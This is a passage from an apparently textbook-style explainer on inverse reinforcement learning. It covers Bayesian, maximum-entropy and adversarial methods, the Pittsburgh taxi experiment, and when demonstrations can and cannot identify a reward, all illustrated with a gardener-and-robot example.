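The linear program uses the transition probabilities for every action, including those the expert never takes. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) tested what happens when the learner has to estimate these probabilities from samples. They generated 30 random MDPs with five states and five actions, and 30 more with seven of each. The rewards from Ng and Russell's program often failed to make the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. This is probably because the program maximises the sum of the margins, so the margin in a single state may be zero, and a small estimation error can make it negative. Komanduru and Honorio instead required a margin of at least 1 in every state and looked for the smallest reward that achieves it. With enough samples,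 this succeeded in almost every trial.

Abbeel and Ng also gave their learner the true transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch an alternative that estimates transitions wherever the expert often goes and treats everything else as a dead end. But the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the cube of the number of states, so it loses one of the main advantages of feature matching.

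The choice of features matters more, because leaving one out can repeat the mistake that inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid. Suppose the designer forgets the flowers and lists only "arriving" as a feature. The gardener's feature expectation is 0.81. A robot that waits for one step and then drives through the tulips also gets 0.81, so by the algorithm's measure it copies the gardener perfectly. The designer no longer has to choose the weights, but still has to list the features that might matter.

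Abbeel and Ng show that the loss grows only in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss, but here that part is the whole penalty for the flowers. The designer could include a separate feature for every state and action, which can express any reward, but the method would then need many more rounds and demonstrations. Inaccurate features also cause trouble. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) added random errors of up to half of each feature's maximum in a gridworld. The max-margin method performed much worse with these errors, while two more-refined gradient methods performed only slightly worse.

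All of these methods also assume that a single fixed reward explains everything the expert does. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which an animal has to reach several goals in turn. If the animal goes left at a junction one time and right another, the linear program is likely to return $R = 0$. They therefore split the recording wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each piece, which requires a way to detect the changes.

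Even one lapse can mislead a method that assumes a perfect expert. If the gardener takes the path on 99 trips and absent-mindedly crosses the bed on the hundredth, and the learner assumes both choices were optimal, then $c$ must be exactly 0.9. Feature matching would do better, producing a robot that crosses the bed about once in a hundred trips, but it cannot identify the crossing as a mistake. Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods, which appeared in 2007 and 2008, give every action some probability and treat the crossing as an unlikely event.

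## How do probabilistic and adversarial methods learn from imperfect demonstrations?

A learner that assumes the gardener always chooses optimally concludes from one lapse that $c$ is exactly 0.9, and a lapse at a second junction can leave no value of $c$ that fits. Suppose the path at the second junction takes four steps and is therefore worth 7.29, and the gardener again takes it on every trip but one. Both of her choices there are optimal only if $9 - c = 7.29$, so $c$ would have to be 1.71 as well as 0.9. If the learner can also change the depot's reward, the only solution is to set the rewards for the depot and the flowers to zero, which makes every route equally good.

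Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such conflicts are common. People make mistakes, and they also respond to things that the learner's state description leaves out. Margin methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, but in both cases there may be no such function.

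### Mistakes as evidence

A behavioural model is an assumption about how an expert's reward produces the expert's actions. The most common alternative to assuming a perfectly optimal expert is to assume a Boltzmann-rational one, who takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))$. This is the exponential formula from entropy regularisation, with ordinary Q-values and $\beta$ in place of $1/\alpha$. The expert chooses at random when the inverse temperature $\beta$ is zero, and her choices approach optimal as it grows. For any positive $\beta$, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

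With $\beta = 1$ and $c = 5$, the path's Q-value is higher by 4.1, so the gardener takes the path with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4.1})$, or about 98.4%. A learner can run this calculation backwards. If it sees her take the path on 98.4% of trips, it can compute the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.9837/0.0163) = 4.1$, which equals the gap between the two Q-values, $8.1 - (9 - c) = c - 0.9$. If the learner also knows that the depot's reward is 10, it can infer that $c = 5$. If she had always chosen perfectly, it could have inferred only that $c$ is at least 0.9.

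A short record gives a rougher estimate. One crossing in 100 trips gives a penalty of 5.5, three crossings give 4.4, and no crossings give an infinite penalty. The estimate also depends on knowing $\beta$, since the same record with $\beta = 2$ would imply a penalty of 2.95.

Mistakes also give information about options the expert should never take. If the lawn is a third route, with a true penalty of 3 for crossing it, the gardener takes the path on 87.8% of trips, the lawn on 10.8% and the bed on 1.5%. She crosses the lawn about 7.4 times as often as the bed, and the logarithm of that ratio, $\ln 7.4 \approx 2$, is the difference between the two penalties. A perfect gardener would cross neither, so a learner watching her couldn't tell which penalty was larger.

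### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this behavioural model into Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible reward function before any demonstration. It then multiplies each of these by the likelihood, the probability that an expert with that reward would have acted as this one did. The result, after rescaling so that everything adds up to 1, is the posterior:

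$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,b;R))}.$$

The likelihood is a simple product because the model assumes that the expert's policy never changes and depends only on the present state. Suppose the learner considers only penalties of 0, 1 and 5, thinks them equally likely, and sees ten trips along the path followed by one across the bed:

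| Penalty $c$ | Prior | After ten trips by the path | After the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | under 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 99.8% | 94.8% |

After the crossing, the learner assigns a slightly lower probability to the gardener caring about flowers. A method that assumed the gardener always chose perfectly would have rejected all three penalties.

When Ramachandran and Amir write out their posterior, they absorb the formula's denominator into a constant, even though the denominator depends on $R$. Taken literally, this would mean that a trip along the path is no evidence about $c$, because the path's Q-value is 8.1 whatever the flowers are worth.

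A designer can add outside knowledge through the prior. A uniform prior assumes nothing beyond a limit on the size of rewards. A Laplacian prior favours reward functions that are close to zero in most states. Under this prior, the most probable reward function given a complete optimal policy is the one that Ng and Russell's linear program finds. In a test on simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states did better than priors that treated every state separately.

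A learner still has to act on one policy, and Ramachandran and Amir prove that it should plan with the posterior mean reward. A fixed policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by visit counts, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward. The best policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value, and so the lowest expected regret.

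Planning with the most probable reward can be much worse than planning with the mean reward. Suppose the posterior gives 60% to $c = 0.5$ and 40% to $c = 5$. A robot that plans with the more probable penalty crosses the bed, with an expected regret of $0.4 \times 4.1 = 1.64$. If it plans with the mean penalty of 2.3, it takes the path, and its expected regret is only $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$.

A large task has too many possible reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate the posterior mean from samples. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves around a grid of reward functions. At each step it picks a neighbour at random and compares its posterior probability with that of the current reward function. It moves if the neighbour's is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. In the long run it visits each reward function in proportion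 to its posterior probability. Each comparison needs Q-values, which normally means solving the MDP again. PolicyWalk saves work by reusing the last optimal policy and correcting it only when the new reward function makes some other action better.

In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards and policies closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The two experts were a Q-learner that had stopped training early and a planner that looked too few steps ahead. Neither was Boltzmann-rational, so the method tolerated at least these two departures from its own model. Large environments have been the greater obstacle. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Bayesian IRL as hard to scale beyond small ones.

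### Whole routes instead of single actions

Ziebart and colleagues object to assigning probabilities one action at a time. If two of three equally good routes begin with the same turn, a Boltzmann-rational driver chooses between the two possible first turns with equal probability, so the third route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Routes with equal rewards can therefore have unequal probabilities, and the best route may not be the most probable.

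Their alternative gives a probability to each complete trajectory. It keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature expectations, but many distributions over trajectories satisfy that requirement. Some are absurd, such as one that matches a driver's monthly motorway mileage by circling on the motorway during a single trip. The principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution that is as spread out as the requirement allows, so it adds no preference among trajectories beyond those needed to match the feature expectations.

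Write $\zeta$ for a trajectory, $f_\zeta$ for its feature totals and $\tilde f$ for the expert's average totals. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) \log P(\zeta)$ subject to $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$. Attach a multiplier $\theta$ to the first constraint and $\eta$ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero:

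$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \eta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

Here $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)$ over all trajectories. The multipliers act as reward weights because a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its total reward, $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$. In the original park, this distribution gives the gardener the same 98.4% as before because she makes only one decision.

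The two models make different predictions when routes branch. If the path splits into two equally long branches around a pond, the route model predicts that she will cross the bed on 0.8% of trips, because there are now two good routes and one bad one. The action model still predicts 1.6%. Whether the lower prediction is an improvement depends on what counts as a route. Splitting the path around a puddle would also halve the route model's prediction, though there is no obvious reason a puddle would make anyone more careful with flowers.

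The weights that match the features are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is $\theta \cdot f_\zeta - \log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the model's own average feature total. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

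the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert tramples less than the model predicts, the weight on trampling goes down. Suppose the learner starts with $c = 0$. The model then expects crossings on 71.1% of trips, while the gardener crosses on 1.6%, so a gradient step of size 1 raises $c$ to about 0.69. The next step takes it to about 1.23. The steps shrink as the frequencies approach each other, and they stop at $c = 5$. Where actions have certain outcomes, the problem has no false peaks on which the search could get stuck.

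The model's feature counts are a sum over all trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them:

1. Give each final state a weight of 1 and work backwards. The weight of an action is the exponential of its reward times the weight of the state it leads to, and the weight of a state is the sum over its actions.
2. Divide each action's weight by its state's weight to get the probability of the action.
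3. Work forwards from the starting state with these probabilities to find how often the model visits each state.
4. Multiply the visits by the features, add them up, and take a gradient step. Repeat until the counts match.

With rewards discounted from the start of the trip, the path's weight at the junction is $e^{8.1}$, or about 3,294, and the bed's weight is $e^4$, or about 55. The path's share of the total weight is 98.4%.

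### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving. The researchers modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible transitions between them. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded the roughly 30% that were too short, noisy or circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn.

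Each method received a trip's start and destination and predicted the route:

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by estimated travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann action model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
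| Boltzmann action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other methods are statistically significant, but learning the drivers' costs by any probabilistic method provides most of the gain over the fastest route. Maximum entropy's shared distance is only about one percentage point higher than the best action model's. Its advantage is clearer in the last column, where a difference of 1.06 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the real routes was nearly three times as high.

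A follow-up, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, compared the approach with direct copying. The copying method was a Markov model, which predicts each turn from what drivers did before at the same intersection. Its routes shared at most 62.5% of their distance with the real ones, less than the fastest route did, because the recordings contained few or no examples for many intersections and destinations. A maximum-entropy model with added features for traffic and time of day reached 82.6%, though it trained on 80% of the trips, so its score isn't comparable with the table above. Copying came much closer when predicting only the next turn, with 86.2% correct against 93.2% for the maximum-entropy model. The results fit the argument that a reward transfers to new situations better than a copied policy.

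### When outcomes are random

Turning a taxi left reliably puts it on the road to the left, but some actions have uncertain outcomes. For these, the 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues multiplies each trajectory's exponential weight by the probability of the random events in it. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has a limited effect on behaviour, and it can be badly wrong in other cases.

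Suppose the robot can also try an old footbridge that holds one time in ten. If it holds, the robot reaches the depot in one step and earns 10. If not, the robot falls into a stream and earns nothing. The bridge earns 1 on average, so a sensible gardener would almost never use it. But its weight in the model is $0.1 \times e^{10} + 0.9 \times e^0$, or about 2,204, compared with 3,294 for the path and 55 for the bed, so the model predicts that she will try the bridge on 40% of trips. The model takes the exponential of the reward before averaging over luck, so the rare success accounts for nearly all of the bridge's weight. A learner using this model would see her avoid the bridge and wrongly infer that she dislikes bridges.

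Gleave and Toyer trace the fault to the quantity that the method maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts, the unpredictability of the expert's actions and the unpredictability of what happens after them. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain results. The repair is to maximise only the first part, the causal entropy:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

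"Causal" means that each action may depend on past states but not future ones (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, 2026). *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, replaced the earlier approximation with an exact treatment of random outcomes. Later work developed the general causal principle.

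Maximising causal entropy while matching features leads to a softened version of the usual recursive equations, known as soft value iteration:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

with $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. The exponentials now apply only to the expert's choices, while chance enters as an ordinary average. The bridge has a Q-value of 1, and the gardener tries it on 0.08% of trips. Where nothing is random, the causal method agrees with the original one.

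The gradient is still the expert's feature counts minus the model's. Gleave and Toyer show that following this gradient also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, which lets a designer replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The feature-matching argument doesn't apply to a neural network, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

### Planning inside the loop

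All these methods solve a planning problem for every reward they try. That is feasible on a road map, but a robot arm moves continuously and has dynamics that nobody has written down, and finding one good policy for it may take hours.

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) swaps the two loops by updating the reward inside the loop that improves the policy. The robot improves its policy a little, tries it out, and uses the resulting trajectories to update a neural-network cost (a reward with its sign reversed). The update uses these trajectories to estimate $Z$, the sum of the exponential weights of all possible trajectories. The estimate divides each trajectory's weight by the probability that the robot would have produced it, so that common trajectories aren't overcounted. As the policy improves, its samples concentrate on good trajectories, which contribute most to $Z$.

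Finn and colleagues trained a robot on 25 to 30 human demonstrations to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup. They also wrote a cost for the dish task by hand, but it made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With the learned cost, the robot succeeded on every dish trial, while an earlier sampling method never did. The robot poured successfully 84.7% of the time when it learned the cost and policy together for each new cup position. Success fell to 34% when the researchers trained new policies on a cost that had already been learned; that cost was accurate mainly near the trajectories used to learn it.

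*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes the planning step from Bayesian IRL in a different way. Computing Q-values from a reward requires solving the MDP, but recovering the reward from Q-values takes only one subtraction per state and action, as in Xu's proof about ties. The method therefore samples Q-values and computes the reward that each set implies. Each step takes little enough computation that gradients can guide the sampling. The method scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems and also handles continuous ones.

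### Training a policy against a classifier

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked whether a learner needs a reward at all if its only goal is to behave like the expert. They showed that running maximum causal entropy IRL, and then ordinary reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, produces a policy with exactly the expert's discounted visit counts, provided the reward can be any function of state and action and isn't penalized for complexity. The reward then serves only as a set of Lagrange multipliers that enforces the match, so a learner could match the counts directly.

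Exact matching would be a mistake with real data. A few demonstrations cover a tiny fraction of the possible states and actions, and the learner would have to avoid all the others. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, instead measures the mismatch with a classifier, a neural network $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a step came from the learner and not the expert. The policy and the classifier pull in opposite directions on

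$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Training repeats three stages. The learner acts with its current policy, the classifier adjusts to separate the new steps from the expert's, and the policy then takes a small reinforcement learning update with $-\log D$ as its reward. Limiting the size of the update keeps noisy estimates from changing the policy too much. Suppose the robot crosses the bed on half its trips. An ideal classifier gives "bed" at the junction a score of 0.97, since nearly all crossings are the robot's, and gives "path" 0.34. The rewards are then 0.03 for the bed and 1.09 for the path, so the robot shifts towards the path.

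Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, against behaviour cloning and scaled-up versions of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and Syed and Schapire's game method. These are the average scores for five tasks with the smallest number of demonstrations, each about 50 steps long:

| Task (demonstrations) | Expert | Random actions | Cloning | Feature matching | Game method | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
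| HalfCheetah (4) | 4,463 | −282 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Walker (4) | 6,717 | 1 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant (4) | 4,228 | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 9,575 | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Reacher (4) | −4.1 | −43.2 | −11.0 | – | – | −67.2 |

GAIL matched the expert on the humanoid, the hardest task, where the two methods with linear rewards got about halfway to the expert's performance. The exception was Reacher, a simple arm, where with four demonstrations GAIL did worse than random actions and cloning came fairly close to the expert.

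GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. On the humanoid, it learned from about 4,000 expert steps but took 75 million of its own, roughly as many as it takes to train an expert on the true reward. The experts were well-trained programs, so the experiments tested scarce demonstrations more than bad ones. Because GAIL matches the expert's visit counts, it also copies the expert's errors. A GAIL robot in the park would learn to cross the flowers on 1.6% of trips, while a robot that inferred $c = 5$ and planned with it would never cross them.

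Nor can a designer extract the missing reward from the classifier afterwards. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, once the policy matches the expert, the best classifier can only guess, and its output is 0.5 everywhere. The reward is then 0.69 for every step, whatever the robot does. A new robot trained on that reward would prefer the path to the bed because it takes longer, and would prefer driving back and forth forever to either. (Their own method, AIRL, gives the classifier a special form so that training does leave a reward behind.)

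GAIL's rewards can mislead the policy even during training. Because $-\log D$ is always positive, it favours prolonging an episode over finishing the task, regardless of how the classifier scores individual steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) gives a three-state example in which, for some discount factors, looping earns more reward than copying the expert. The same bias helps in tasks such as walking, where an episode ends when the robot falls, and almost any positive reward may be enough to keep the robot upright. A GAIL policy that walks well is therefore weak evidence that the classifier learned what the expert was trying to do.

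## What can an expert's behaviour never reveal about the reward?

A perfect gardener who always takes the path shows only that $c$ is at least 0.9, so a learner may settle on $c = 1$ and behave perfectly until the park changes. If building work lengthens the path to six steps, the path is worth $0.9^5 \times 10$, or about 5.9. With $c = 1$, the bed route is worth 8, so the robot drives over the flowers. With the people's $c$ of 5, that route is worth only 4, so each crossing has a regret of about 1.9.

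More demonstrations on the old path would not have prevented this, because gardeners with $c = 1$ and $c = 5$ behave identically there. The reward is only partially identifiable, which means that several reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

A Boltzmann-rational gardener gives more away. If she takes the path on 98.4% of trips (with $\beta = 1$), it is worth 4.1 more to her than the bed, so $c$ is 5 if a delivery is worth 10. But suppose the learner doesn't know the depot's reward, and call that reward $D$. The path is worth $0.81D$ and the bed $0.9D - c$, so the learner has one equation for two unknowns:

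$$c - 0.09D = 4.1.$$

A penalty of 5 and a delivery worth 10 satisfy this equation, and so do a penalty of 4.1 and a delivery worth nothing. The second pair would describe a gardener who doesn't care whether the parcel arrives.

Cao and colleagues give the general form of this ambiguity for maximum causal entropy experts, who maximise their reward plus an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$. Take the expert's policy $\pi$ and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Then the reward function

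$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

explains the policy perfectly, and $v$ is its value function. To check this, add the discounted value of the next state to $R$. The Q-values come out as $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. In the exponential formula for the best policy, $v(s)$ is the same for every action and cancels, which leaves $\pi$.

Counting parameters gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The $n$ missing numbers are the values $v(s)$. Behaviour can show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state.

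Changing $v$ amounts to potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state. They prove that, if the learner knows $\beta$ or $\alpha$, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy behaviour each determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

Perfectly optimal behaviour determines much less about the reward, since it shows which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, some reward functions share all their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

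If a perfect expert breaks ties by habit, her behaviour may not even reveal which policies are optimal. Suppose the gardener always takes the path when the two routes are equally good. She then behaves the same way with $c = 0.9$ as with $c = 5$. A learner that infers $c = 0.9$ will rate both routes equally, so its robot may cross the flowers even in the park where it learned. To rule this out, the expert has to take every optimal action sometimes, and the learner has to assume that she does.

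These results assume that the learner knows the expert's whole policy, but recordings of a perfect expert cover only the states she visits. Suppose a robot in the middle of the flower bed could end its trip by digging up the bulbs. The gardener never goes there, so the learner can't rule out a reward of 100 for digging, as long as the penalty for entering the bed is at least 81.9. With a smaller penalty, she would have gone in to dig. A robot given this reward would dig up the bulbs if it slid into the bed by accident. A Boltzmann-rational gardener is more informative, since she eventually tries everything within reach.

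### When the ambiguity does no harm

A robot doesn't need the expert's exact reward function if every reward function that fits the expert's behaviour leads to the same decisions. Skalse and colleagues count data as good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that purpose.

Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy experts pass this test when the reward will be used for planning in the environment where they gave the demonstrations. Shaping and redistribution don't change how a reward function ranks policies there, so all the candidates rank policies the same way, and the STARC distance between any two is zero. For example, a robot that wrongly concludes the gardener is indifferent to deliveries still takes the path.

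If the expert is optimal and uses all her optimal actions, the candidate reward functions agree only on which policies are best, so the robot is safe if its training finds one of those policies.

### What happens when the environment changes

The guarantee no longer holds if the discount factor changes. The true reward gives −5 for the first step onto the bed and 10 for arriving at the depot. If we give the middle of the bed a potential of 10, then at a discount factor of 0.9 the first step earns $-5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 4$ and the step from there to the depot earns $10 - 10 = 0$. Experts of the standard kinds behave the same under both rewards at this discount factor, so a learner might well infer the second one.

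Now suppose the depot starts handling hot meals, and the operators lower the discount factor to 0.5 because delays matter more than before.

| Discount factor | Bed, true reward | Bed, shaped reward | Path, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $-5 + 9 = 4$ | $4 + 0 = 4$ | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | $-5 + 5 = 0$ | $4 + 0 = 4$ | 2.5 |

The robot now drives over the flowers, although the path is better under the true reward. The potential added reward at the first step and subtracted a larger amount at the second. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two amounts cancel, but at 0.5 the discounted subtraction is too small to offset the addition.

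A smaller change in the discount factor can have the same effect if the potential is larger. With a potential of $X$ on the bed, a change from 0.9 to $\gamma$ shifts the value of the bed route by $(0.9 - \gamma)X$. When $\gamma$ is 0.89, a potential of 410 is enough to make the robot cross. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any change of discount factor, in any environment where the agent's choice ever affects where it goes.

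The preference for small rewards in Ng and Russell's linear program does not always exclude such rewards. The shaped reward in the table (4, 0 and 10) is smaller in total magnitude than the true one (−5, 10 and 10), so this preference would favour the wrong candidate.

A change in the robot's abilities can also break the guarantee. Suppose the learner has settled on the same shaped reward, the discount factor stays at 0.9, and the park buys a new robot that can reverse. Potential shaping would give a reward of −10 for reversing out of the bed, which would cancel the gain from entering it. But the old robot never reversed, so the learner has no evidence about this step and gives it a reward of 0. Driving into the bed and backing out forever is then worth $4/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 21, compared with 8.1 for taking the path. The new robot therefore ruins the flowers and never makes a delivery.

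Redistributing reward over next states can produce even worse results. The robot with slippery wheels slips into the flowers on one trip in ten along the path. The true reward of −5 for slipping averages −0.5 per trip, and so does a reward of 9,044.5 for slipping and −1,005.5 for staying on the path. If wear raises the chance of slipping to 11%, the true average falls to −0.55 and the other average rises to 100.

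Skalse and colleagues prove that this works in general. Wherever an action's transition probabilities change, some candidate that fits the old behaviour gives that action any average reward we choose in the new environment. Skalse and Abate show that after a change in even a single state, the candidates include pairs that come as close as we like to ranking all policies in opposite orders. They illustrate this with a slippery grid on which a move may go straight or diagonally to either side, each with equal probability. Two reward functions both favour moving right on this grid. When the moves become reliable, one of them still favours moving right and the other favours moving left. (A reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal would do this, since the three average 1.)

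These theorems describe the worst case for a learner that considers every possible reward function. A sensible prior would give little weight to a reward of 9,044.5 for slipping into flowers. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates can help. For example, if the learner considers only reward functions that reward a single transition, no two of them differ by potential shaping, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. But the expert's reward has to satisfy the restriction, and behaviour in one environment often can't show whether it does.

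Real data may also be more informative than a single park. The taxi drivers in Pittsburgh drove to thousands of different destinations, each of which made the road network a slightly different task. The model also based every road segment's reward on the same 22 features, so it could hardly represent a potential that varies from street to street. This may partly explain why the rewards learned from the drivers could predict trips outside the training data.

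### Watching the expert in several environments

The simplest remedy is to change the length of the path and watch the gardener again. If the gardener takes a nine-step detour but crosses the bed when the detour is ten steps, $c$ must be between 4.7 and 5.1, whereas the gardener's behaviour in the original park was consistent even with a $c$ of 500.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea into a general method for perfect experts whose reward depends only on the state they reach. No experiment can reveal the units of the rewards or a constant added to all of them. The paper treats this ambiguity as harmless and shows that well-chosen experiments can remove all other ambiguity.

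Suppose first that the experimenter can build any environment. The method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the expert choose, in each pair, between staying where she is and moving to the other state. Her choice shows which state has the higher reward. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst one.
2. For every other state, let the expert choose between staying there and a gamble that leads either to the best state or to the worst. Adjust the odds of the gamble until she is indifferent.

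If the depot is worth 10, the bed −5 and the path 0, the gardener is indifferent between staying on the path and a gamble with a one in three chance of ending up at the depot and otherwise in the bed. This puts the path's reward one third of the way from the worst reward to the best. Each choice the gardener makes halves the range of possible odds, so ten choices determine the odds to within a thousandth. One experiment can test all the states together, and a million states would need only about 50 experiments.

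The expert has to choose perfectly every time, though, and the experimenter has to offer choices that are impossible in practice, such as a gamble between eternity at the depot and eternity in the tulips. The paper therefore also considers an experimenter who must choose from a fixed list of environments. A greedy rule picks whichever environment is guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining rewards, and needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan.

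The paper tests this on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. The experimenter can only add or remove walls. With a single maze, even the best maze and settings left an error of more than 5 in at least one square, so the learner could hardly distinguish the large reward from the small ones.

An expert whose choices include some randomness needs far fewer environments. Suppose the learner watches a second gardener who has the same reward function but a discount factor of 0.5. She takes the path on 92.4% of trips, which means that it is worth 2.5 more to her than the bed. If nothing except the flowers and the depot carries a reward, the learner now has two equations:

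$$c - 0.09D = 4.1, \qquad c - 0.25D = 2.5.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $0.16D = 1.6$, so $D$ is 10 and $c$ is 5.

Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for maximum causal entropy experts. One expert's behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, but the same reward function has to fit both experts, which gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknowns. If the two environments or discount factors differ enough that these equations have only trivial solutions, the reward is determined up to a constant. The park has too few choices to meet this condition, so the example above worked only because we assumed that most of the rewards were zero.

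Two discount factors that differ enough in theory may still be too close in practice. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the two equations are almost the same, and subtracting them gives $0.0079D = 0.079$. An error of 0.05 in one measured difference would then change the estimate of $D$ by more than 6, and reducing the typical error for the first gardener to 0.05 would take about 25,000 recorded trips. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error would change $D$ by only 0.3. The method also requires both gardeners to have the same reward function, which may not be true of two real people.

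### Learning from a deadline

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) shows that a single environment can be enough if the expert has a fixed number of steps and only her choices are random. For a maximum-entropy expert, the logarithm of the ratio between two trajectories' probabilities is then the difference between their total rewards, so her behaviour reveals that difference. A constant reward would make all her trajectories equally likely, so it can't explain every possible behaviour, as it could for a perfect expert.

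Randomness in the environment can prevent an expert's behaviour from revealing the reward. Kim and colleagues give the example of a world where every action leads to a random state. One state may have a much higher reward than the others, but no action makes the expert more likely to reach it, so she acts at random, as she would if every state had the same reward.

To recover the reward for each step from the total for each trajectory, the learner has to solve a system of linear equations with one equation per trajectory. The solution is unique only if the trajectories are varied enough.

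The deadline helps because the expert's behaviour changes as it approaches. On her last step, if nothing she does affects what happens after the deadline, she compares only the immediate rewards, so her choices reveal the differences between them. On the step before, she also considers which state she will be in for the last step. The change in her odds of choosing each action between these two steps shows how the rewards available in one state compare with those in another, which an expert without a deadline never reveals.

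Cao and colleagues extend the result to random environments with enough different actions. For deterministic environments, they show it is enough that the expert can stay in her starting state, can reach every other state within $d$ steps, and has a deadline of at least $d+1$ steps. In every case, the expert's reward must not change over time, and the learner must know the deadline and what the expert receives at the end.

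### The same problem in economics

Economists who estimate preferences from choices over time face the same ambiguity. In their models, people choose optimally but respond partly to circumstances the researcher can't observe, so their choices look random to the researcher. Rawat and Rust explain that a standard assumption about these circumstances leads to the same exponential choice probabilities as the maximum causal entropy model. The data therefore leave the same $n$ numbers undetermined. Cao and colleagues say their result is similar to one that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published in 2002, using a different form of randomness.

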